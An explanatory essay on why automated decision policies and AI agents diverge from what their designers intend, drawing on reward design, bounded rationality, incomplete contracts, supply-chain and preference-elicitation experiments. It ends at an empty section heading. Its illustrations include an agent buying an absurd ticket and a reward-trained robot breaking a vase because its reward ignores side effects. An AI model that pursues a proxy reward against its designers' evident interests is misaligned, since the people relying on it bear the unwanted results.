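# The gap between what designers intend and what automated decision policies do

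## From an intention to a running policy

An automated decision policy chooses an action for each situation without a person deciding each case. Spam filters, benefit calculators, trading programs and AI agents that book travel all run on such policies. What a policy does often differs from what the people who set it up wanted. Economists treat this gap as a kind of principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf. AI researchers usually call it misspecification or misalignment.

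*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the everyday example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, though nothing has malfunctioned. The traveller would have ruled out the layover if asked, but the instruction specified only the two cities and the lowest price.

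Several steps lie between the traveller's wish and the night in the transit lounge, and part of the wish can be lost at each step. The traveller wants a low fare, a bearable journey, and arrival before the event that prompted the trip. The traveller could not list every want if asked, because a dislike of nineteen-hour layovers only comes to mind when one turns up. The stated intention, meaning what a person says the policy should do or achieve, includes only one of these wants.

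The specification is what the machine receives: code, parameters, a reward, training data, a written instruction. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) also include the environment in which a system learns and the algorithm that trains it. The traveller supplied one sentence of the specification, and developers supplied the rest. If the developers' search tool returns fares without baggage charges, "cheapest" has a meaning the traveller never chose. A designer is anyone who specifies part of a policy, so even this small purchase has several designers.

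A policy maps situations to actions, and one specification can lead to more than one policy. Kenton and colleagues point out that many models can fit the same training examples equally well and pass a test on similar examples, but some of them do badly when the situations change. An agent might therefore handle "cheapest" sensibly on the routes its developers tried and oddly on others.

Outcomes are a step further from the intention, since they depend on the world as well as the policy. A fare may rise between the search and the purchase, or a hundred other agents may be trying to book the same seat.

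### Written policies and trained ones

People write every step of a rule-based policy. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, had members of the public write small policies of this kind. Groups of four paid into a common pot over ten rounds, and in some groups each player had to program a delegate, a program or AI agent that decides in a person's place. The players entered how much the delegate should pay in response to each level of the others' average payment in the previous round. They then entered a second set of responses and the pot size at which the delegate should switch to it.

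Anyone can read such a policy in full, but reading it does not settle how it will behave alongside other policies. Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated wrote a program that paid the same amount whatever the others did. Yet most of the programs paid a roughly steady amount from round to round when they ran with the others in their group.

Nobody writes the steps of a learned policy. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and an algorithm looks for a policy that makes the total score high. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, set out the standard formalism. A policy π gives, for each state s and action a, the probability of taking a in s. Running it produces a trajectory τ of states and actions, and training aims to raise the discounted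 return:

G(τ) = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward function, t counts the steps, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. The designer chooses r and γ, and training then determines what the system does in each state.

Chess has a clear outcome to reward, a win or a loss. For most tasks that matter, as Kenton and colleagues observe, people find it hard to define and measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In the flight case the proxy is price, which reflects part of what makes a ticket a good buy and which an agent can read off a screen.

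Even specialists often don't record the full specification. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviews ten publications on self-driving systems that learn from rewards. Only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The researchers learned the other nine specifications by writing to the authors. A reader who has only the publication cannot tell whether a car's odd behaviour came from the reward or from a later step.

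The travel agent fits neither type neatly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable parameters and planning programs, to agents that compose a course of action at runtime. A developer can inspect or test a fixed policy before anyone uses it, however complicated it is. The plan to route the traveller through a distant hub did not exist until the traveller typed the request, so the developers could test only the system that generates plans. That system is still a policy in the broad sense, since a trained model is a fixed function when it is used, but no one could write out the mapping.

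### Bounded rationality

Even a careful designer can leave things out. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, spent much of his career studying why. His Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), revisits the argument of his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. The classical model of choice requires a person who knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, is certain how much those consequences will matter, now and later, and can compare them all on one consistent scale. Real people have limited information and limited powers of calculation. Simon called choosing under those limits bounded rationality.

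Simon had made the point formally in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In the classical model, a chooser must specify every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences". Simon used two chess positions to gauge how difficult this is. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking for clearly won positions and working towards them, he could limit his search to fewer than a hundred.

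Simon's example of a house sale shows what people do instead of optimising. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and must answer each offer before the next arrives. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, and the second is better, but the seller may never have the two in hand together. The best rule is to refuse, on each day, any offer below the price the seller could expect by holding out and choosing optimally from then on. Calculating that price requires virtually complete information about the probability of every later offer. A seller who lacks this information does what Simon called satisficing, which means starting with a high threshold, adjusting it as offers come in, and taking the first offer that meets it.

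Simon's rule also applies to choices with several dimensions, such as jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. It sets a minimum on each dimension and accepts an option that meets them all. People probably book their own flights in a similar way, with one limit on the fare and another on the hours lost. The traveller's instruction replaced those limits with a single quantity to minimise. The traveller did have a limit on layovers, but didn't state it.

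Designers work under the same bounds when they write specifications. In his lecture, Simon says they can look for the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. He had simplified in this way in work with three colleagues on how a factory should set production and employment when orders fluctuate. The full problem required too much computation, but if every cost curve is quadratic, the best decision rule is linear and needs only the expected level of future sales, so a firm can calculate it. Although the rule is optimal in the assumed world, it is at best satisfactory in the actual one, and the size of the gap depends on how far real costs differ from the assumed curves.

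Proxies have the same origin. In the mid-1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims but fought over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much either kind of spending contributed to the shared aims, so each man judged by a more immediate goal that he could connect with action. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children play with adult help. Simon's lecture lists this replacement of abstract goals with tangible, measurable subgoals among the standard ways of making an intractable decision tractable. He added that people's experience, organisation and self-interest all influence which subgoal they choose,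 so a proxy reflects the viewpoint of whoever picked it.

Simon said his 1955 paper relied on "casual empiricism" about how people choose. Better evidence came in 1958, when he and a colleague, Dearborn, analysed how executives had read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives mostly identified a problem of internal organisation.

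Foster also applies satisficing to AI agents, since an agent cannot compute the best plan over all possible futures and has to settle for one that looks adequate. This means a designer may also forget to specify how good a plan must be to count as adequate.

### Measuring the gap

To study the gap, researchers need something observable to stand for the intention. They have mainly used the designer's later choices, a known measure of task success, or the outcome the designer predicted.

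Ellis and Huang had subjects tell an agent how to choose between lotteries and then choose between similar lotteries themselves. The score was the share of choices on which agent and person agreed. An agent with no information about the person agreed 65% of the time, so raw scores overstate how much the instructions helped. The experimenters did not tell subjects the purpose of the later choices, so that nobody would choose merely to match their instructions.

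The yardstick misses any difference between what people choose and what they want. Ellis and Huang mention that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the person favors the present or wants to look good. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a metric for comparing a reward function with a person's preferences, similarly warns that the metric can mislead the designer if the preferences people supply do not reflect their true beliefs.

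Delegation may also change people's preferences. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments by Terrucha and Köbis in which people control a delegate by writing its rules, setting its goals, selecting its training data or composing its prompt. The act of delegating still appeared to shift what people preferred, or how they would have acted in person. If that holds up, a delegate that plays differently from its owner is not necessarily making an error, because the owner may have wanted it to.

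A known task metric avoids these puzzles by fixing the goal in advance. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simulated creature on a small grid, where success meant the number of time steps, out of 200, that the creature spent free of hunger. They then compared the best policy under each submitted reward with the best policy under the metric. For 53% of the participants, the two policies differed in at least some layouts of the grid. The result is unusually clear because the experimenters supplied the goal. Outside the laboratory, as Booth and colleagues concede, specifying such a metric is often hard, and their method would not readily carry over. A task metric also does not capture anything lost from the intention before the metric was written. For example, the flight to Washington is a complete success if it is scored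 on fare alone.

Comparing a policy's results with its designer's predictions is the measure closest to surprise, which is how most people notice the gap in practice. Ellis and Huang asked subjects to guess how many choices each agent would get right, and then checked. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that participants wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people to a group effort. But a designer can correctly predict a bad result or be surprised by a good one, so the accuracy of a prediction doesn't show whether the designer got what they wanted. Designers can also predict wrongly because they misjudged the other players, even when the policy itself is exactly what they meant.

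### Failures of foresight, and two things that resemble them

Kenton and colleagues note that a reward function can be wrong because it contains bugs, or because it lacks important details that never occurred to the designer. A bug is a slip, in which the designer knew what to write but wrote something else, and a second reader or a test can catch it. Rereading will not reveal a case that nobody has thought of, which is also why economists regard most contracts as incomplete. Evidence that people make slips is therefore a reason to check more. If they also fail to foresee cases, that is a reason to monitor the policy once it is running and keep the power to change it. Slips may not even count against delegation, because people who act for themselves make them too. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues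 (2024) conclude that choosing the wrong delegate does less harm than making mistakes when acting for oneself.

It is harder to tell when a stated intention is insincere. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could have an agent divide money for them. People tended to choose the agents who gave away the least, and used the delegation to deflect blame. An observer who believed such people when they claimed to be generous would record a gap between their intention and the result, even though the agent had done what they wanted.

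Experiments can discourage people from misstating their aims by tying pay to the results. Ellis and Huang based part of their subjects' pay on what the agents chose, and Booth and colleagues offered a bonus for the best-performing creatures, so participants in both studies could lose money by misdescribing what they wanted. Records of deployed systems rarely offer that assurance. If an agency announces that a program exists to make payments accurate, but the program mostly cuts them, the agency may have failed at its stated aim or may be hiding a different one. The payment data would look the same in either case.

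## Why designers cannot foresee every case

A shop that automates its refunds might record twenty yes-or-no facts about each request, such as whether the item arrived broken, whether the customer has a receipt and whether the item was a gift. Twenty such facts can combine in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) ways, and each additional fact doubles that number. A designer who spent one minute on each combination and worked eight-hour days would need about 2,185 working days, or nearly nine years, to review all the combinations of twenty facts.

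Designers group situations together instead of deciding each combination of facts separately. A single line such as "refuse any request made more than 60 days after purchase" settles 524,288 combinations at once. This grouping depends on the assumption that the other nineteen facts stop mattering on day 61. The same line applies to a customer who discovers on day 61 that a heater catches fire and to one who no longer likes its colour.

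Checking a few facts at a time is more realistic. Twenty facts make 190 pairs, each with four possible combinations of answers, so a designer could check all 760 in under thirteen hours. Groups of three give 9,120 combinations, which would take nineteen working days. This would catch many problems caused by two or three facts together, but not problems that arise only when four facts combine.

Most designers probably think through only a few dozen cases that are typical or have caused trouble before. This is sensible if a few kinds of request are much more common than the rest. Suppose the fifty most common combinations make up 95% of a shop's requests. A designer who reviews only those fifty covers nearly all of the requests by looking at 0.005% of the possible situations. But if the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, 500 of them will still be decided by rules that someone wrote with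 other cases in mind.

The count also understates the difficulty, because the twenty facts may leave out one that matters. Someone with enough time could find a combination of the listed facts that causes trouble, but more time spent on the list will not reveal trouble caused by a fact that nobody thought to record.

### Incomplete contracts

People who write contracts have the same difficulty, and economists have studied it for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to machines. It starts with the complete contingent contract, an ideal taken from the economist Oliver Williamson's *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). This contract states what the agent will receive for every action in every state of the world, and a court or another party can enforce it. Under such a contract, the agent would always have reason to do what the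 principal wants.

Real contracts fall well short of this, even brief ones that look complete. One example in the paper is a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. Taken literally, it requires the farmer to deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas are rotten, though neither party means it to.

Designers want a reward function to cover every action in every state, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it is incomplete for largely the same reasons that contracts are. The simplest reason is what Simon called bounded rationality, the limits on what people can foresee and work out. Because of these limits, machines have harmful side effects that their designers never thought to penalise.

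Thinking and drafting also cost money, so people leave out cases they could have foreseen. Suppose a lawyer would charge $200 to write a clause for an event that happens once in a thousand contracts and costs $5,000 when it does. The expected loss on one contract is $5, so the parties are right to leave the clause out. But an automated policy runs many times. In a program that handles 10,000 transactions, the same clause would prevent an expected $50,000 of losses. Designers of widely used policies therefore have less excuse for skipping rare cases than people who sign a single agreement, although they are also more likely to meet cases no one could have foreseen.

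Contracts leave out other terms because nobody could enforce them. A family hiring a carer may want kindness most, but a court cannot verify kindness at reasonable cost, and the parties may struggle to define it unambiguously. Economists call such qualities non-contractible. The equivalent for a learning system is a goal that designers know about but cannot implement with existing techniques. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car can reasonably reward fast arrival without speeding or crashing, but would find it hard to reward the small accommodations to other drivers that keep traffic moving.

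An omission of this kind also affects how much weight the remaining terms should have. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasurable one. In their example, a school might do better to pay a teacher a fixed salary, because pay based on test scores would shift lessons towards test practice. By the same logic, improving each part of a specification separately can make the whole worse. A designer who cannot reward cooperative driving, for instance, may need to reward speed less than would otherwise be best.

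In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that if a contract cannot cover everything, someone must have authority over whatever it leaves out. In their theory, the owner of the asset has that authority, and joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose decisions outside the contract affect profit most. Sometimes it is best for the principal to sell the firm to the agent, so that the agent gains or loses from every consequence of a decision, including those the contract does not mention.

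Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what it would mean to sell the firm to a machine. They suggest that the designers of a system that labels photographs on a social network might also reward it for the network's size, its advertising revenue and an absence of bad publicity. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and an error like that probably hurts all of those measures. But one label among billions barely changes a company's revenue, so the signal would be weak and slow, and revenue is itself only a proxy for what people care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that to sell the firm to a machine in full, a designer would have to give it the true human utility function, and no one knows how to write that down.

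Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or they may expect a judge with better information to settle whatever comes up. Designers do the same when they release a system and intend to revise its reward later, which exposes people to the reward's flaws in the meantime.

A contract may also have a gap because someone who knew about an awkward contingency did not mention it, since doing so would reveal private information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this explanation applies less well to machines, because designers do not bargain with them over rewards. The problem could still arise between the people involved. For example, a vendor who knows that its software handles certain cases badly has little reason to tell the customer who is writing the requirements.

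### What fills a gap

Human contracts work fairly well despite this, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate why with an example borrowed from AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk round the vase, even if their contract didn't mention vases.

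A human worker's contract includes more than its written terms. If she breaks a vase, a court might make her pay for it, or she might lose her job, get a reputation for clumsiness, or feel ashamed. She and her employer both knew about these implied terms when they made the agreement, so they could safely leave a great deal unsaid. Law and custom fill in the rest of the contract, but a robot has no access to either unless somebody builds it in.

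Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix one case out of an unlimited number. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible does not work either, because moving boxes is a disturbance. What people would want also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, hardly anyone will care about the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that machines learn to predict which actions a given community would condemn, and count that condemnation against an action. They regard this as separate from learning one person's preferences, because norms belong to groups.

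The analogy with contracts is strained in two ways. Unlike an employee, a machine has no wages, friends or sleep to lose. A court can order its owner to pay, which gives the owner a reason to improve the specification, but only after the machine has broken the vase. Contract theory also deals mostly with agents who have interests of their own, whereas a machine starts with only the goal its designer supplies. The paper's answer is that a conflict appears as soon as the reward differs from what the designer wanted, because the system then earns reward by acting against the designer's interests. This is convincing for a system trained to maximise a reward, but it hardly applies to a refund rule, which maximises nothing and goes wrong only in cases its author left out.

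Language models have partly changed this since 2018. The robot in the example had no information about vases, while a model trained on human writing has seen a great deal and can often supply a term that the user left unsaid. But a model that can state a norm may still fail to act on it in the middle of a task. Custom also cannot fill gaps that depend on the individual, such as how much extra the traveller to Washington would pay to avoid a night in a transit lounge.

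### Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences

Contract theorists mostly attribute gaps to the cost of information. The American sociologist Robert Merton had already given a wider explanation in his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, where he asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody planned.

The first reason Merton gives for failures of foresight is ignorance. In 1935 scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and became a serious pest themselves. Merton did not think more research was always the answer, because acquiring knowledge takes time and energy that people also need for other things.

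He distinguished ignorance from error, and was most interested in errors of habit. People repeat a procedure because it worked before, without noticing that conditions have changed. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) call this methodical rigidity and cite the historian Barbara Tuchman, who observed of German planning before 1914 that armies prepare for the last war. The same tendency affects anyone who writes a policy from past cases, because they have no other cases to work from.

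Merton's next source of unforeseen results was the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the intended result so much that they do not consider any others. His example was Adam Smith's merchant, who seeks only his own profit but benefits society, as if led by an invisible hand. Merton chose a welcome consequence so that readers would not assume unforeseen results are always bad.

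Values can have a similar effect when people act because they believe the act is right and do not ask what will follow. Merton drew on Max Weber's account of Protestant asceticism, in which believers worked hard and spent little because their faith required it. They accumulated wealth as a result, and that wealth then weakened their asceticism.

The last source, peculiar to human affairs, is that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Marx forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. In Merton's view, the spread of that message helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. On a smaller scale, a spam filter that is accurate when it goes into service may lose accuracy because senders learn which words it blocks.

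These sources call for different remedies. Time and money can reduce ignorance, and an outside reviewer may notice a habit. These remedies help little when a designer could have foreseen a consequence but did not look, because the main goal seemed so important or because looking seemed disloyal to a principle. Even a perfect description of today's cases would not be enough once people start to react to the policy. Merton argued from history and other scholars' work, so his essay does not show how common each source is.

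### The beer game

Experiments can show how well people foresee the results of their own decisions, at least in small artificial systems. The best known is the beer distribution game. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed how people play the game, which teachers at MIT had by then used for nearly three decades.

Four players run a supply chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player fills incoming orders, then orders more beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews it. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost down, but players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

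Customers buy four cases of beer a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the end of the game. Nothing else outside the supply chain changes. Yet in virtually every game, the players produced a large wave of orders that grew as it moved up the chain. Stocks ran out, backlogs built up until around weeks 20 to 25, and then far more beer arrived than anyone needed.

| Position | Average peak order (cases a week) | Average cost | Benchmark cost |
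|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | – | $2,028 | $204 |

The figures come from eleven games with 44 players. Sterman had records of 48 games but dropped those with serious bookkeeping mistakes, which probably removed some of the worst performances. The system is too complicated for anyone to calculate the lowest possible cost, so the benchmark is the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule achieved in simulation with the same limited information the players had. Teams spent about ten times that amount.

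To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each one's orders:

Oₜ = max(0, L̂ₜ + α · (S′ − Sₜ − β · SLₜ))

O is the number of cases the player orders in week t. L̂ is the demand the player expects, S is the stock in hand minus any backlog, and SL is the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet received. S′ is a target for stock and supply line together. The player orders enough to cover expected demand, plus a correction, where α is the share of the shortfall the player tries to make up each week and β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account.

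β is the fraction of the supply line, meaning goods ordered but not yet received, that a player takes into account. A player with a β of 0 ignores orders until they arrive. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet. The best value in simulation was 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five had values above two-thirds.

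The factory manager in one team had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0, so each week the manager's rule added 65% of any shortfall to the order and ignored cases already on order. If such a manager is 30 cases short and nothing arrives for three weeks, the rule adds about 20 cases to each week's order, or about 60 cases to fill a gap of 30. In the actual game, this manager's orders reached 50 cases a week when the distributor's had reached only 20, and the factory later had 69 cases it could not sell. A manager in another team, who counted all the cases on order, received much more erratic orders from the distributor and smoothed them out.

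On average, the fitted rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. When Sterman ran the game again with the fitted rules in place of the people, costs fell by about 5%, because the rules applied each player's method more consistently than the player had. The rules still reproduced the players' misunderstanding.

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Some refused to believe the real figures. The players had caused the wave themselves but blamed the customers, so when he asked how they might improve, many wanted better forecasts of demand. A designer who took the same lesson from a bad month would improve the forecasting and leave the ordering rule unchanged.

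### Towns, bathtubs and department stores

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used larger simulations. In one, which he describes in *The Logic of Failure*, people tried to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa. A typical participant increased the food supply and improved medical care, and for some years all went well. But food production rose by a steady amount each year while the population grew exponentially, and famine followed.

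In a longer study, Dörner and his colleagues had 48 people each act as mayor of a simulated town, with almost dictatorial powers, for ten simulated years. The town, Lohhausen (Greenvale in the English version of the book), had a municipal watch factory, a bank, shops and doctors, and the program tracked more than 2,000 variables. Many mayors ruined the town, but others did well. The successful ones made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and considered how a measure in one area would affect the rest. Intelligence test scores predicted success poorly. Because Dörner sorted the mayors by their results, it is hard to tell whether these habits helped the town prosper or whether prosperity may have made the habits easier to keep up.

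Both simulations are so complicated that people might fail at them only because they can't keep track of many things at once. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) removed almost all of the complexity. They gave 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT, a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%). Only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were.

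The third question requires no arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, at minute 13. The most common wrong answer, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when the gap between the lines was widest. These students had assumed that a quantity peaks when the flow into it peaks, which Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic.

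They then tested other explanations one at a time. Reducing the data from thirty minutes to twelve did not help significantly, and neither did replacing the graph with a table or plain text. Students did no better on a version about water in a bathtub than on the one about the store, although with only 13 to 18 students in each group, that comparison could have missed a moderate effect. In a final experiment, 282 students drew their own graphs of the number of people in the store. About 46% drew the wrong shape, and 71% of those copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

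Many automated policies regulate a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as a waiting list, a cash balance or a stock of spare parts. A clinic, for example, might bring in extra staff when new referrals rise and send them home when referrals fall. Under this rule, the waiting list can keep growing long after referrals have peaked, because it grows whenever more patients join than leave. Anyone who thinks the list rises and falls with referrals will not see the fault by rereading the rule.

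### Artificial tasks and the effects of practice

These are games, and real managers have more time, more information and more at stake, so the results may not carry over to them. Sterman accepts part of this objection, saying it is not credible that a manager would forget goods on order. But he suggests that the supply line is hidden in real markets, where a property developer, for example, knows its own building plans but not its competitors'. He also shows that between 1947 and 1987 American output of materials fluctuated more than output of consumer goods, as one would expect from the game. Other things could make output vary more at the start of a supply chain, so this pattern fits his explanation but does not prove it.

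Studying real disasters has drawbacks too. Dörner and Güss point out that investigators who work backwards from a bad outcome will find errors that were hard to see at the time. They also point out that sound decisions sometimes end badly. In a simulation, researchers can watch the decisions before anyone knows the result.

A more serious limitation for automation is that the participants made decisions week by week, and could change their minds, instead of writing a policy. Someone who writes a policy has longer to think and can test it in simulation before it runs, which should help. But the policy will keep applying the same rule after a person would have noticed the beer piling up. The experiments show that people misjudge delay and accumulation, but not how much of that misjudgement ends up in the rules they write.

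*Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, a later experiment on managing a new product, addresses some other criticisms of earlier studies. It notes that they often left out markets, gave people no chance to learn and did not vary the strength of the feedback. When the experiment included all three, average performance improved with practice, but strong feedback still did as much damage among experienced players as among new ones.

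People improve slowly when told that an answer is wrong. Cronin and colleagues let 32 undergraduates leave early once they had answered every question about the store correctly, and marked their mistakes after each attempt. On the first attempt, 16% correctly identified when the store was fullest, and 81% had done so by the seventh. The rest still had not found the answer when the hour ended. The improvement may overstate what the students learned, because a student who is told that minute 8 is wrong can try another prominent point on the graph.

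Dörner taught some of his town's mayors general principles about feedback, critical variables and setting priorities. They said the training was moderately useful, but their towns did no better than those of the mayors who had not received it.

### The case for simple rules

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for much of his career that in an uncertain world it is often better to include less in a policy, although the preceding points suggest that designers should include more.

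One rule he has studied, "take the best", predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It starts with the most reliable clue, perhaps whether each city has a top-division football team. If only one does, the rule picks that city and ignores the other clues. Otherwise, it moves on to the next clue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on twenty sets of real data. On the data the researchers had used to set up the regression, it got 77% of comparisons right and take the best got 75%. On new data, take the best got 71% right and regression 68%.

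The reason is statistical. A rule's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from a rule that is too simple for the facts. Variance is error from chance details of the cases used to set the rule up, and it tends to grow as the rule gets more flexible. Noise is whatever no rule could predict. When cases are few, a simple rule can have less error overall because its lower variance more than makes up for its added bias. A designer who writes a clause for each of forty old complaints risks high variance, because some of those clauses will fit chance details of the complaints.

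In investment, for example, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal reported in 2009 that none of fourteen optimising methods consistently beat splitting the money equally among the available assets. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it did better.

Simple rules are also easier to review. A refund policy that uses three yes-or-no facts covers eight situations, and its designer can go through them all in eight minutes. But the designer has reviewed only the policy, and the requests still differ in the seventeen other ways the policy doesn't take into account.

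Another of Dörner's simulations, in which people directed fire brigades, provides a counterexample. A rule such as always keeping the brigades widely spread failed in the long run, because the right deployment depended on the wind, the water supply and the number of fires already burning. A useful rule had to take several conditions into account together. Gigerenzer could accept this, since he claims only that a simple rule works when it suits its surroundings. But then somebody has to know the surroundings well enough to choose the rule, so part of the problem that simplicity was supposed to avoid remains.

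The beer game supports both of them. The rule that kept costs to $204 is short, forecasts customers' behaviour using only a running average of recent orders, and has the same form as the rules that describe the players who spent $2,028. The players did badly because they gave too little weight to the beer they had already ordered, not because their rules were simple. Those orders were on the record sheet in front of them.

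## Putting a preference into words

Players in the beer game had a record sheet to consult, but people who instruct an AI agent in ordinary language rarely have a written list of their preferences. Someone who asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday doesn't mention their preferences about the time, the price, the noise or the walk from the station.

The agent must settle all of these points anyway, since it cannot book a table without choosing a time. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats this as a normal part of delegation. A user may find it difficult or impossible to specify every plan and sub-goal in advance, so the user supplies a goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. This is also why agents are useful, since a passenger who had to dictate every turn to a driverless taxi would gain little from it.

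When an instruction leaves something out, a language model mostly falls back on what people in general seem to want. This default is often a good guess. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, even the agent with no information about a person did clearly better than chance.

Taste in books probably varies more. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees of the AI company each brought a book to give away and told the company's model Claude what they liked to read in a five-minute chat. An agent then traded for each employee with other people's agents. Each employee also ranked ten books, which make 45 pairs. The agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their owners did, about five pairs more than guessing would achieve. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about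 people, not because they traded badly.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people describe themselves, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. It is unclear which kind would guide an agent better. A statement can be as precise as the person is able to make it, while a few choices are consistent with many preferences. But people often choose easily between two options and then struggle to explain why.

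Ellis and Huang compared the two with 267 adults in the United States. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, for instance because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, with similar average payouts and no obvious shortcut, and six tested for inconsistencies that the standard theory of choice rules out. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. Subjects could look back at their own choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, which served as the test.

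The experimenters set up two agents for each subject, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. One had the 13 earlier choices and the other had the prompt. They also tried agents with less information and a conventional economic model fitted to each person's choices.

| Information about the person | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
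| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a conventional economic model | 75% |

On average, showing an agent a person's past choices works only slightly better than stating the preference in a prompt. Out of 13 new decisions, the agent with the past choices got about 9.6 right and the agent with the prompt about 9.2. The difference is statistically clear and appeared in the easy, hard and inconsistency-testing pairs alike. An agent with no information would have got about 8.5, so the prompt achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the choices did.

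More usefully, two choices were enough to match the prompt when both came from the hard pairs or both came from the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way, so the answers reveal little about any one person.

No agent could have matched every choice. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, the economists who devised several of the hard pairs, found in 2017 that many people change their answer when asked the same hard question again. The conventional model did about as well as Claude with the same data, which suggests that both used most of the information in it.

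The design made past choices more useful than they often are elsewhere, because most of the new pairs were slightly altered versions of old ones. In two of them, the experimenters had only multiplied the prizes by ten. An agent could do well by finding the matching old pair and repeating the person's answer. But the traveller to Washington may never have chosen between a cheap ticket with a nineteen-hour layover and a more expensive one without it, in which case the agent would have no answer to repeat.

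### Why people's prompts fell short

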